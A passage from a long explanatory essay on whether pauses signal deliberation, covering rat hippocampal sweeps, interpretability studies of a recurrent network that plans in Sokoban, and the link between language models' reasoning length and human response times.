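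The sweeps depended little on where a rat could go. They passed through the walls of the box and over the edges of raised tracks, into places no rat had visited. They continued in the dark, in a new room, and in REM sleep. They alternated most reliably when a rat was running fast and straight, whereas during VTE a rat pauses and looks back and forth between its options.

Vollan and colleagues suggest that alternation is an efficient way to sample the surroundings. They simulated an agent with no goal and no options to weigh, which pointed each sweep wherever it would overlap least with earlier ones. When the agent moved in a straight line, its sweeps soon began to alternate between two directions, about 33 degrees to either side.

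Nakano and colleagues used a simulation to explain how sweeps into empty space could look like visits to the arms of a maze. Their simulated rat ran up the 1-metre stem of a T-maze. During the second half of each theta cycle, an internal position signal moved away from the rat at 8 metres a second, 20 degrees to the left on one cycle and 20 degrees to the right on the next, regardless of the maze's shape. Each place cell fired according to the straight-line distance between its place field and the signal's position. They then decoded the spikes in the usual way.

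With these settings, a sweep lasts 50 milliseconds and covers 40 centimetres, ending about 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 14 centimetres to the side.

- If the rat is 30 centimetres from the junction, a leftward sweep ends 8 centimetres beyond the top of the T and 14 to the left. The nearest place on the track is in the left arm, so the decoder will tend to return the left arm.
- If the rat is 60 centimetres from the junction, the same sweep ends beside the stem. The nearest place is now on the stem, so the sweep looks like an ordinary glance ahead.

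The simulated activity therefore seemed to alternate between the left and right arms, although nothing in the simulation represented an arm as an option. The geometry may also explain why alternation between arms grows stronger near a junction, which would otherwise look like good evidence of a decision.

Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings from a real rat that had run an M-shaped maze in Vollan and colleagues' experiments. The recordings included 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells from the entorhinal probe. On the way out, hippocampal activity alternated between the left and right arms, and matching entorhinal cells fired roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier. Hippocampal activity also alternated on the way back, when the rule always required a turn into the centre. Pairs of cells even alternated at the outer corners, where the rat could only continue round the bend.

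If alternation is about as common at a forced turn as at a fork, we can infer very little from alternation at a fork about whether the rat is deliberating. But that conclusion depends heavily on one well-trained rat. The result was also weaker at one corner than at the others, and the rat sometimes stepped into the small dead end at a corner before turning, so the turns were not entirely forced. Entorhinal activity leads hippocampal activity, but this doesn't prove that the entorhinal cortex drives the hippocampus, since both could be following a third region.

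Vollan and colleagues leave some room for the older interpretation. They say that even with a built-in side-to-side mechanism, sweeps could line up with paths to a goal after training.

### Sweeps that point to the goal

Yu and colleagues tested that possibility. On most mazes a rat faces its goal and runs towards it, so a sweep towards the goal is also a sweep straight ahead. They avoided this overlap by analysing recordings from the Honeycomb maze, a set of 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower. The rat has to reach an unmarked platform whose position it has learned. It waits on its current platform for about ten seconds, and then two neighbouring platforms rise, at least one of them nearer the goal. The rat steps onto one and waits again. Because the route is indirect and the rat often turns round repeatedly while it waits, the direction it faces, the direction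 it moves and the direction of the goal often differ.

Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats. The sweeps pointed towards the goal much more consistently than towards where the rat was moving, and hardly followed its head direction. When the rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps ran backwards past the rat. After the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps of the four rats that learned the new position pointed more towards it than towards the old one.

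To compare waiting periods, Yu and colleagues needed a measure of how tightly the sweeps gathered around one direction. If θⱼ is the angle between the *j*th of N sweeps and the goal, then

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_j \cos\theta_j\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_j \sin\theta_j\Big)^2}$$

R is 1 if all the sweeps point the same way and 0 if they spread evenly around the circle. Four sweeps at 10 and 30 degrees to either side of the goal give an R of 0.93. Sweeps clustered around a wrong direction could also give a high R, but here they mostly centred on the goal.

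The most useful comparison uses sweeps from the last five seconds before the platforms rose: 24,200 from waits that led to a correct choice and 7,938 from waits that led to an incorrect one. The rats made more mistakes when they were farther from the goal, but sweeps also gathered more tightly around the goal direction at long distances, so a simple comparison would have mixed up the two effects. After adjusting for distance, Yu and colleagues found that the sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices (p = 0.03, or 0.01 when they matched waits by distance). With five rats and one-sided tests, this evidence isn't overwhelming, but an analysis of the individual sweeps supported the same conclusion.

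While the rats waited, how closely their hippocampal activity followed the goal was related to whether they chose correctly, but their behaviour did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect choices. A behaviour-only monitor would have recorded a rat turning on a platform in both cases, with no obvious sign of the neural difference. With so few animals, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in behaviour.

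The rats' turning looks like the scanning that researchers count as vicarious trial and error (VTE) at junctions. But the rats were doing it before they knew which two platforms would rise, so they could not have been comparing the two options. At most they were keeping track of the goal or preparing for whichever platforms came up. Turning like this is therefore not enough to show that a rat is weighing its options.

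### Alternation and goal direction

Some findings show sweeps swinging from side to side regardless of the task, and others show them pointing at something the rat remembers. These findings mostly concern different properties of sweeps, so they conflict less than they seem to, and a model built by Yu and colleagues shows how one mechanism could produce both. In the model, a ring of cells, each representing a direction, steers the activity of a sheet of place cells. Cells that have just fired respond less for a while, so the next sweep tends to go somewhere else. This alone makes the model's sweeps alternate to the left and right of the direction of movement. When Yu and colleagues added a signal for the direction of the goal, the sweeps turned towards the goal.

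The same model shows that goal-directed sweeps are weak evidence of deliberation, because nothing in it compares two actions. The goal's direction is an input to the model, perhaps from the prefrontal cortex or from the retrosplenial cortex, a region that represents important locations. A rat whose brain worked like this would know where its goal was, which a rat following a stored turn would not need to know. But it could reach the goal without weighing up any routes, by always taking the platform that lay closer to the goal's direction.

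| Recordings | Situation | What the sweeps did | Did the rat have a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Redish | T-junctions | Went down one arm, then the other | Yes |
| Kay and colleagues | Running towards a fork | Alternated between the paths | Yes |
| Vollan and colleagues | Open box, raised tracks, REM sleep | Alternated left and right | Mostly no set options |
| Nakano and colleagues | Return trips and outer corners | Alternated between nearby parts of the maze | The rule or the walls fixed the turn |
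| Yu and colleagues | Waiting on a platform | Pointed towards the goal | Not yet |

Some of the conflict is real, however. In the M-maze the side arms run back alongside the stem, so a rat on its way out has the food behind it. If sweeps always pointed to the goal, they should have pointed backwards there, as they did on the Honeycomb maze. Nakano and colleagues instead found them alternating ahead of the rat, and say it is unclear how the goal-signal models could produce useful sweeps in that maze. Sweeps may work in more than one mode. Nakano and colleagues also cite newer recordings by Vollan's group in which entorhinal sweeps turned towards food or another salient object. They cite work by Comrie and others, too, in which hippocampal activity represented distant places according to the current rules and rewards. It is hard to see how a fixed side-to-side rhythm could produce that activity.

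The recordings show that rats represent places they are not in, and sometimes a remembered goal, which counts against the view that they only react to what is in front of them. Alternation between two arms is now weak evidence that a rat is considering both, and none of the recordings shows the comparison that deliberation requires.

### Silencing the hippocampus before the rat sets off

Sweeps could accompany good choices without contributing to them. A more direct test is to switch off this activity just before a choice and see whether the choice gets worse. This is also more precise than permanently damaging the hippocampus. Rats with such damage show about as much vicarious trial and error (VTE) as before, but their brains have had weeks to adjust.

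In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) studied rats searching for food in a large square arena. Each day one of six sand-filled wells held food, and the rats had to remember which one 90 minutes later. One group started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember the well's position relative to the room. The other group started from the same box throughout each day and could learn a direction relative to their own bodies. Hiding the landmarks with curtains reduced the first group to near-random search but made no difference to the second, so the two groups were finding the food in different ways.

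Gobbo and colleagues recorded place cells in the ten seconds before a rat left its start box. Cells with fields at the wells were active while the rat was still in the box, up to a metre and a half from the well they represented. In rats that used the room to navigate, cells for the correct well were more active before the rat went straight to it than before it dug somewhere else first. Even on the first trial of a day, when no rat could know where the food was, activity favoured the well the rat would visit first. In these rats, that preference also grew as departure approached.

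The calcium imaging result is closer to a choice in progress than anything in the theta recordings, because several destinations appear in the neural activity and the signal for the eventual one grows relative to the others. But the rat might equally have picked a well at the start and recalled it more and more strongly. Calcium imaging is too slow to show sweeps, so it cannot show whether the rat returned to each option in turn.

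In other rats, Gobbo and colleagues made cells in CA1, the hippocampus's main output region, sensitive to light, and shone light on them while the animal was in the start box. Rats that relied on the room then made worse choices. Rats that relied on their own direction chose as well as before, as did control rats whose cells did not respond to the light. Keeping the light on for the rest of the trial did not significantly worsen the choices of rats that relied on the room any further, which suggests that much of the important activity came before the rat set off.

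Silencing also made rats wait longer to leave after the door opened, again only if they relied on the room. These rats had less of the relevant hippocampal activity while they waited, and then made worse choices. A long pause can therefore mean that deliberation is failing, rather than that the animal is thinking harder.

The experiment shows that a choice based on the layout of the room depends on hippocampal activity beforehand, but not what that activity does. A rat that recalled one well without considering the other five would suffer just as much from losing the memory. The light also suppressed ripples, so the loss of replay could explain the errors as well as the loss of sweeps could. And the rats that used their own direction chose one well out of six without this hippocampal activity, so choosing among several destinations does not always require it.

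Evidence about the theta rhythm gives less support to the idea that rats use sweeps to weigh their options. Nakano and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers interfered with the medial septum, a small region deep in the brain that helps to drive the rhythm, when rats were at particular points in a maze. In one, rats performed worse after disruption on the return arm but not on the outward stem, where they were approaching the choice. In the other, stimulation on the stem again did not impair performance, but stimulation in a waiting area reduced ripples and accuracy. Nakano and colleagues conclude that theta may matter for storing memories, and that rats may rely on replay to retrieve them.

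These results fit both the normal-looking sweeps on the error runs of Tang and colleagues' rats and the effect of silencing brain activity in the start box. Together they suggest that, at least in well-learned memory tasks, the hippocampus may do its part before the animal reaches the junction. Any comparison of options would then happen in a part of the maze where researchers don't count head movements. This inference combines results from different mazes and different ways of disturbing the brain, and a task with unfamiliar offers might give a different result.

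### An experiment that could decide

Nakano and colleagues propose using an F-shaped maze, where both arms branch off the same side of the stem. In a T- or M-shaped maze, the two options lie to the left and right, so sweeps that alternate sides in a fixed rhythm would point toward both. In the F-shaped maze, the rat can follow the same rule as before, but left and right no longer correspond to the two options.

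If activity still alternates between the two arms, the task must be shaping the sweeps, wherever in the brain that happens. If the sweeps keep alternating left and right, half of them will point to the side with no arms, and the alternation between options should break down. In that case, if the rats do worse in the F maze than in the T maze, they may have been using the left–right sweeps, even if those sweeps arose for another reason. If they do equally well, they probably didn't need them.

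Sweeps that followed the two arms of the F would show that the hippocampus represents the options. To test whether the rat compares them, an experimenter could put a different food in each arm and then devalue one of the foods outside the maze. Yu and colleagues suggest interfering with particular phases of the theta cycle. Interference late in the cycle, when the cells for places ahead are firing, would remove most of a sweep while leaving the rat's sense of its current position largely intact. If the rat uses sweeps to compare outcomes, this interference should disrupt the first run after devaluation but have little effect on a routine lap.

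The same experiment could test whether VTE reflects deliberation by scoring every lap for hesitation. If it does, sweeps should reach both arms more often on laps when the rat stops and looks back and forth than on laps when it runs straight through. If sweeps reach both arms equally often on both kinds of lap, the main hippocampal evidence that VTE reflects deliberation would be lost, whatever the sweeps turn out to be for.

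## Do trained networks pause because they are planning?

Researchers can restore a trained network to an earlier state, give it more time and see whether it chooses differently, which they cannot do with a rat. They can repeat this thousands of times and record every unit as they do. The most useful case so far is the network that plays Sokoban, which sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box.

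### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the kind of recurrent network whose internals later researchers studied. Its three layers run three times at every step, and each layer keeps separate activations for every square of the board. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

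Guez and colleagues called their approach behaviourist. They asked what we should say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge planning by whether an agent can cope with new layouts, learn from few examples, and improve when it has more time. To test the effect of extra time, they gave the agent up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level. It solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

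Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and examined which levels improved. With six thinking steps, the network newly solved about 7 percent of the levels and newly failed about 2 percent. The newly solved levels were mostly ones where an early push does lasting damage. Without the extra time, the network placed its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels. In one of them, it first pushed the wrong box, then blocked a second box while trying to move a third. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

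### Pacing before the first push

In ordinary play, the network gets no extra time to compute before it acts. It loses 0.1 points for every step, compared with the 1 point it gains for getting a box onto a target and the 10 it gains for finishing the level. The original network also had no option to stand still. Yet the network sometimes moves in a loop without touching a box.

Pacing can still increase the network's expected reward. A loop of four moves loses 0.4 points, so it is worth making if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than 4 percentage points (ignoring the other rewards, and the discount that training applied to later ones). But pacing on every level would probably reduce the expected reward. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, worth about 0.47 points of bonus, while six penalised steps would have lost 0.6 points. The network therefore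 does best if it paces only on the levels where it needs to.

The timing of the loops fits the planning explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 loops on medium levels, counting overlapping loops as one, and most began within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a later talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gave a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3. The mean is higher because a minority of loops start much later in the level.

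They also checked the state of the network's plan when it paced. For each square, a probe read from the network's activity whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. They compared these predictions with what the agent went on to do, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of predicted pushes that happened, and R is the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted. If a probe predicts 20 pushes, 12 of them happen, and the agent makes 24 in all, then P is 0.6, R is 0.5 and the score is about 55 out of 100. Ordinary accuracy would make the probe look better than it is, because most squares never have a box pushed off them.

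Plans are usually worse at the start of a level, when most loops happen, so the researchers paired each step in a loop with a non-looping step at the same point in another game.

| Hard levels | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| Plan score (at the start, for loops) | 51 | 68 |
| Change in plan score per step | +0.96 | +0.60 |
| Growth in plan length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the agent paced when its plan was unusually poor for that stage of the game. The faster improvement during loops is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan that scores 51 has more room to improve than one that scores 68. Each step in a loop closed about 2.0 percent of the remaining gap to 100, compared with about 1.9 percent for other steps. We should expect the rates to be this close, since the network does the same amount of computation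 at every step. Looping delays the first push while the plan improves, but doesn't make the network improve the plan faster.

### Taking away the reason to pace

This evidence is correlational. Difficult boards might cause both poor plans and walking that serves no purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this possibility in three ways.

Researchers first gave the network six thinking steps before it could move, and about 75 percent of the loops in the first five moves disappeared. If the loops were a fixed reaction to certain opening boards, they should have appeared six steps later, because the thinking steps changed the network's internal activity but not the board.

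Next, the researchers waited until the network was about to begin a loop, and replaced the loop with the same number of thinking steps, during which the agent stood still. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the loop for at least the next 30 steps, which is about the length of a typical solution. So in those cases, standing still worked about as well as walking. Unlike a rat that turns its head, the agent was not moving to get a better view.

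Both results leave open the possibility that the loops are mistakes a half-trained agent makes until it has somewhere to go. To test this, the researchers trained new versions of the network that could also wait. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for a wait was set at 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05. As the penalty for waiting fell, the networks waited more and walked in loops less, and the combined number of steps stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the loops had been mistakes, the networks should have kept making them and added waits on top. Instead, waiting replaced many of the loops, as if the networks needed a certain amount of delay and used the kind with the smallest penalty.

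The time-penalty experiment is less clean than the other two, because each penalty required newly trained networks, and the share of levels they solved ranged from 70 down to 60 percent. But all three results would be a strange coincidence if pacing had nothing to do with computing time. I think the first and third are the most persuasive, because one changes how much time the network needs and the other changes the penalty for using it.

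### Loops with other causes

Some loops are unrelated to gaining time to plan. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it circles until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded loops after the last placed box from one experiment because the number of these loops would mostly have reflected the time limit. An observer who doesn't know that the level is lost could mistake this circling for planning.

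Other loops come from a plan that changes too late. In one hand-made level, the agent could take either of two equally good paths to a box. It went three steps to the right, came back, and went left. When the researchers edited its activity on the first step to favour one path, it took that path without turning back. This behaviour looks much like a rat hesitating at a junction, but it is closer to the conflict that made the wheeled robot swerve in its T-maze than to a deliberate delay. In another level, the agent kept pushing one box onto a target, removing it, and putting a second box on the same target. This repetition was a failure of planning, and more time would not obviously have helped.

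Accidental loops also seem to occur in ordinary play, since plan scores improved no more during many loops than outside them. A smaller network, with one layer that runs once per step, also paced, but thinking steps removed only about 60 percent of its early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues infer from this that more of its loops were accidental.

Reading the network's activity did not make the loops easy to sort. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was currently in a loop scored 31 out of 100, compared with 13 for a rule that always answered yes. The network seems to pace without clearly representing that it is pacing, so watching the board is a better way to detect loops than using this probe.

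### One plan or several?

Even a loop that gives the agent time to plan isn't necessarily a sign of deliberation, since the agent could be building a single plan. To find out whether the agent was deliberating, researchers had to establish what the plan consists of and how the network makes it.

The probe for box movements predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues changed its activity as little as they could while forcing the probe to give a different answer. If *h* is the activity at a square, *p* is the probe's list of weights for a direction, and α is the score they wanted that direction to have, the new activity is

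$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

The product *h·p* is the current score. If it is 4 and the target is 30, the formula adds enough of *p* to raise the score by 26. On average, the box moved in the new direction 49 percent of the time. Edits that would have jammed a box against a wall often failed. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious jam.

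Bush and colleagues ran a simpler test on 400 small levels, each with a short route and a long one. They weakened the network's representation of the short route and marked the first step of the long one. When the two routes were for the agent, it took the long one and solved the level 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which layer they edited. When the two routes were for a box, the figure was 56 to 81 percent. Edits of a similar size in random directions worked much less often.

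The network has a plan and acts on it, but it is less clear whether it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They could read the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares it was going to visit, and they found no separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

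Bush and colleagues leaned towards the planning explanation after watching plans form. In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have shut the agent out of the space it needed to finish. Within a few rounds of computation, the plan had switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, several paths grew at once, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. They compare this to a parallel search from both ends.

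The researchers' examples are suggestive, but they come from hand-made levels, and the researchers describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. When a good plan replaces a bad one, it could also be a single plan being revised. There was no evidence yet that the network held two routes at once, or that some process chose between them.

### Two routes and a winner

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supplied much of that evidence. They looked directly at the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Many turned out to stand for a direction of movement. If the "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. The connections between channels then build routes roughly like this:

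1. The picture of the board activates a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Connections extend each fragment of path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a path that runs into them and weakens it, so another path can take over.
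4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several of these steps by changing them. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying paths. Wiping what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percent, against 10.5 percent for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41 percent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In one level, the researchers changed the negative activity at a wall to positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

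The best test of search was a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network generates more than one candidate and has a mechanism that selects one, which is close to what the earlier paper looked for and failed to find.

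However, the network seems to choose whichever route connects first or most strongly. In another level, the researchers planted two routes in the network's activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7, leaving out two squares from each. The network chose the long one because that route reached the target with stronger activity. When they left out three squares from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Short routes usually take less time to build, so the network usually chooses them even though it doesn't represent their length.

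Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path strength works somewhat like a value, and that the network is therefore a real mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues had worried about. In their talk they more cautiously called path strength "sort of a value function", and that caution seems right. The network represents where two pushes would lead and settles on one, so in a level like this it deliberates in a fairly limited sense. But no one has shown that it compares two complete solutions, and the researchers cannot yet explain how it decides when to leave one box and move another. They also found that small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can alter which plan the network chooses.

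Four more networks trained from different starting points had the same main components, which makes it less likely that this one was a fluke. All five had the same architecture and played the same game.

### Why the plan takes time

This mechanism also explains why pacing helps. Each connection carries information only to neighbouring squares, so a path has to grow a little at a time. In one enlarged level, the paths from the box and the target had grown 7 to 10 squares after four steps. A network that pushes a box on its first move may do so before the two parts of its planned path have met.

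If this is right, the length of a pause depends a lot on how far the network's paths have to grow, and less on how many options it weighs. Two earlier results agree with this. Extra thinking helped most on levels with long solutions, and it did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to examine. A long route with no alternative might therefore produce more pacing than a close choice between two short ones. Rats and people in Restaurant Row hesitate most over close choices, so the same sign may reflect different difficulties in different agents.

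Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. The mutual suppression between directions appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their own network throughout its first 50 million steps and found that the copies whose plans a probe could read well were also the ones that gained from extra time.

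### A network that cannot pace

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network with many layers but no memory. It chooses each action from the current board alone, so it would gain nothing from pacing. If such a network always takes its top-rated action, it can't escape a loop, because it will make the same choice each time it returns to the board where the loop began.

Yet the ResNet seems to hold a plan.

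| Network | Memory between steps | Probe score for future pushes | Early loops removed by thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, run three times | Yes | 86 (hard levels) | About 75 percent |
| One layer, run once | Yes | 72 (medium levels) | About 60 percent |
| ResNet | No | 84.5 (medium levels) | Cannot use them |

The scores come from different sets of levels, so small differences between them mean little. But the probe could predict the ResNet's pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80 percent accuracy. The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer within a single step, rather than from one step to the next as the recurrent networks' plans did.

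Bush and colleagues provide some evidence that a ResNet can also act on such a plan. They studied a different network, with 24 blocks of layers. Plans for boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and plans for the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first worked out where the boxes should go and then how the agent could get behind them. Editing the plan in the first block reliably changed the agent's route. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary, and in two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had not formed a working plan by the tenth block.

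Pacing in the recurrent network is therefore decent evidence of planning, but a lack of pacing is no evidence against it. The ResNet plans between seeing the board and making a move, so an observer can't see it planning. This doesn't settle whether language models do something similar.

### A network built to pause

The Sokoban researchers had to work out what their network was doing while it paced. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) avoided that problem in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* by designing the pause themselves. Their network moves through a four-by-four maze where stepping off one edge brings it back on the opposite side. It first has to find a hidden reward. It then repeatedly starts from random places and has to get back to the reward as often as it can in 20 seconds.

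At each turn, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout it simulates up to eight moves, using its own policy to choose them and its learned model of the maze to predict where they lead. It then receives the simulated route and a prediction of whether that route reached the goal as inputs. Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network had to learn when they were worth running.

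A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it saves time overall if it avoids more than 0.3 moves on average. The trained networks used rollouts on about 30 percent of turns, or roughly 11 percent of their time. They used rollouts more often early in a trial and far from the goal, when there was more to work out.

An observer who knows this network's design can be certain that a pause contains planning, because a rollout is the only thing the network can do without moving. It is less certain that the network is deliberating, because each rollout tests only one route. The network becomes more likely to take the route's first step if the rollout succeeds and less likely if it fails. Several rollouts in a row can amount to a comparison, but a single successful one may only confirm what the network was about to do.

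The researchers also tested whether planning made the pauses useful. The more rollouts they forced the network to run before it set off, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to reach the goal. The benefit was much smaller when they let the rollouts run but withheld the results, so the network gained mainly from the imagined routes and only a little from the extra computation. The network collected fewer rewards when they forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing. The second result shows that the network had learned to pause at the right moments.

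Jensen and colleagues then compared the network with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated how long each person spent thinking before a move by allowing for the time that person took to respond when the best route was marked. People thought longer in situations where the network was more likely to run a rollout, but the correlation was weak (0.19). Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time (0.27), and after controlling for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07. The network therefore explains some of the variation in how long people pause to think, but most of it remains unexplained.

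In rats, the length of a pause did not show whether the animal was planning. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a known "home" location in a changing maze. The rats did not wait longer when home was farther away. They had to stop anyway, to eat and then to sit out a delay before the next reward became available, so they could plan without losing time. Hippocampal recordings from the same stops contained a hint of planning. When a replayed path reached home without crossing a wall, the rat was more likely to set off in the direction of that path's first step, and this did not happen on trips where the rat could not know where the food was. The Sokoban agent's loops are informative largely because they carry a penalty, whereas a rat's pause during a forced wait looks the same whether or not it is planning.

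## Does a language model's written reasoning show an open decision?

A language model can write out doubts and abandoned approaches whether or not it is still choosing, because it learned to write partly from people who were thinking on paper. These passages look more like deliberation than any movement of a rat's head does, but they don't by themselves show that the decision is still open.

We can call a decision open if what the model writes next could still change its answer. The same written long division could come from a student who doesn't know the result until the last line or from a teacher who may have known it from the start. Written reasoning is a good counterpart to a rat's pause only if the model, like the student, is still working out its answer as it writes.

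### Longer reasoning on harder problems

As with rats, much of the evidence comes from timing. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people took over the same problems, using seven tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive judgements. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across task averages. The second figure rests on only seven points, so one or two tasks that are slow for both people and the model could account for much of it.

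Another difficulty is that long problems take people longer to read and give a model more to restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) dealt with this in an experiment with 120 people and 160 short puzzles. Each puzzle gave the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

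The length of a puzzle correlated with people's response time at 0.67, so Arthur used partial correlations, which remove the part of a correlation that a third factor explains. If x is the length of the reasoning, y the human response time and z the length of the problem, then

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose reasoning length correlated at 0.5 with both response time and problem length. Given Arthur's correlation of 0.67 between problem length and response time, controlling for problem length would reduce the correlation between reasoning length and response time to 0.26. Problem length would therefore account for about half of the apparent match.

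With this control, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur prompted it to think step by step. The difference between the two DeepSeek models could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Averaging the reasoning length over 25 runs with some randomness raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.41 to 0.55. The length of a single piece of reasoning is therefore a noisy measure, as a single response time is.

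Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, set the difficulty in advance. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. A much more offensive term in one post can be enough to decide the choice, but when both posts contain the same term, the reader has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. People took 31 percent longer over pairs with the same term, and six reasoning models wrote 51 to 306 percent more. The inputs were similar in length, and Davidson adjusted for the small differences that remained.

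For individual decisions, the correlation between the time a person took and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of terms. Average reasoning length can therefore identify the kinds of decision that people find hard, but the length of a single piece of reasoning is weak evidence about that decision.

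### Effort, habit and copied length

Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that models may simply have learned to be wordy. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov's group found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks.

Hu and Wang answered by comparing sums that differed in one respect, such as the number of digits or whether the sum required carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the GPT-OSS models wrote more for the harder kind. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the length of the larger model's reasoning followed the same pattern. A uniform habit of wordiness would not produce such differences, but a more specific habit might, if the model had learned that sums with carrying usually come with longer workings.

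Hu and Wang also varied the effort setting. This barely changed the match with human response times, but it also barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic, and changed it only modestly on other tasks. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when a model reasons for longer.

The training method seems to matter. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models that developers had trained to copy its reasoning. The correlation between reasoning length and human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 0.34 for the smaller models, down from 0.53 before that training. The extra text was still useful, since average accuracy rose from about 86 to 90 percent, but its length became a poorer guide to what people find hard.

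Hu and colleagues suggest that the copying models lengthened their earlier output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem was. That can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated correlations on logarithms of length. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The copying models must have lengthened some texts more than others, in a way that had little to do with how hard people found the problems.

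Long reasoning can also be a sign of failure. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that reasoning was 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, across all the model sizes and task types it covers. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, or a model may keep writing after it has gone wrong, much as the Sokoban network moves in circles after making a level unsolvable.

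Even if the length of a model's written reasoning matched the difficulty of the problem perfectly, this would not show that the decision was still open while the model was writing. A teacher who already knows the answer also takes longer to work through a long division on the board than a short one. To find out whether a decision is open, researchers need a way to estimate the model's answer before the model gives it.

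### Three ways to detect an answer before the end

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions with four options. They then tried to predict each model's final choice from successively longer portions of its reasoning, using three methods:

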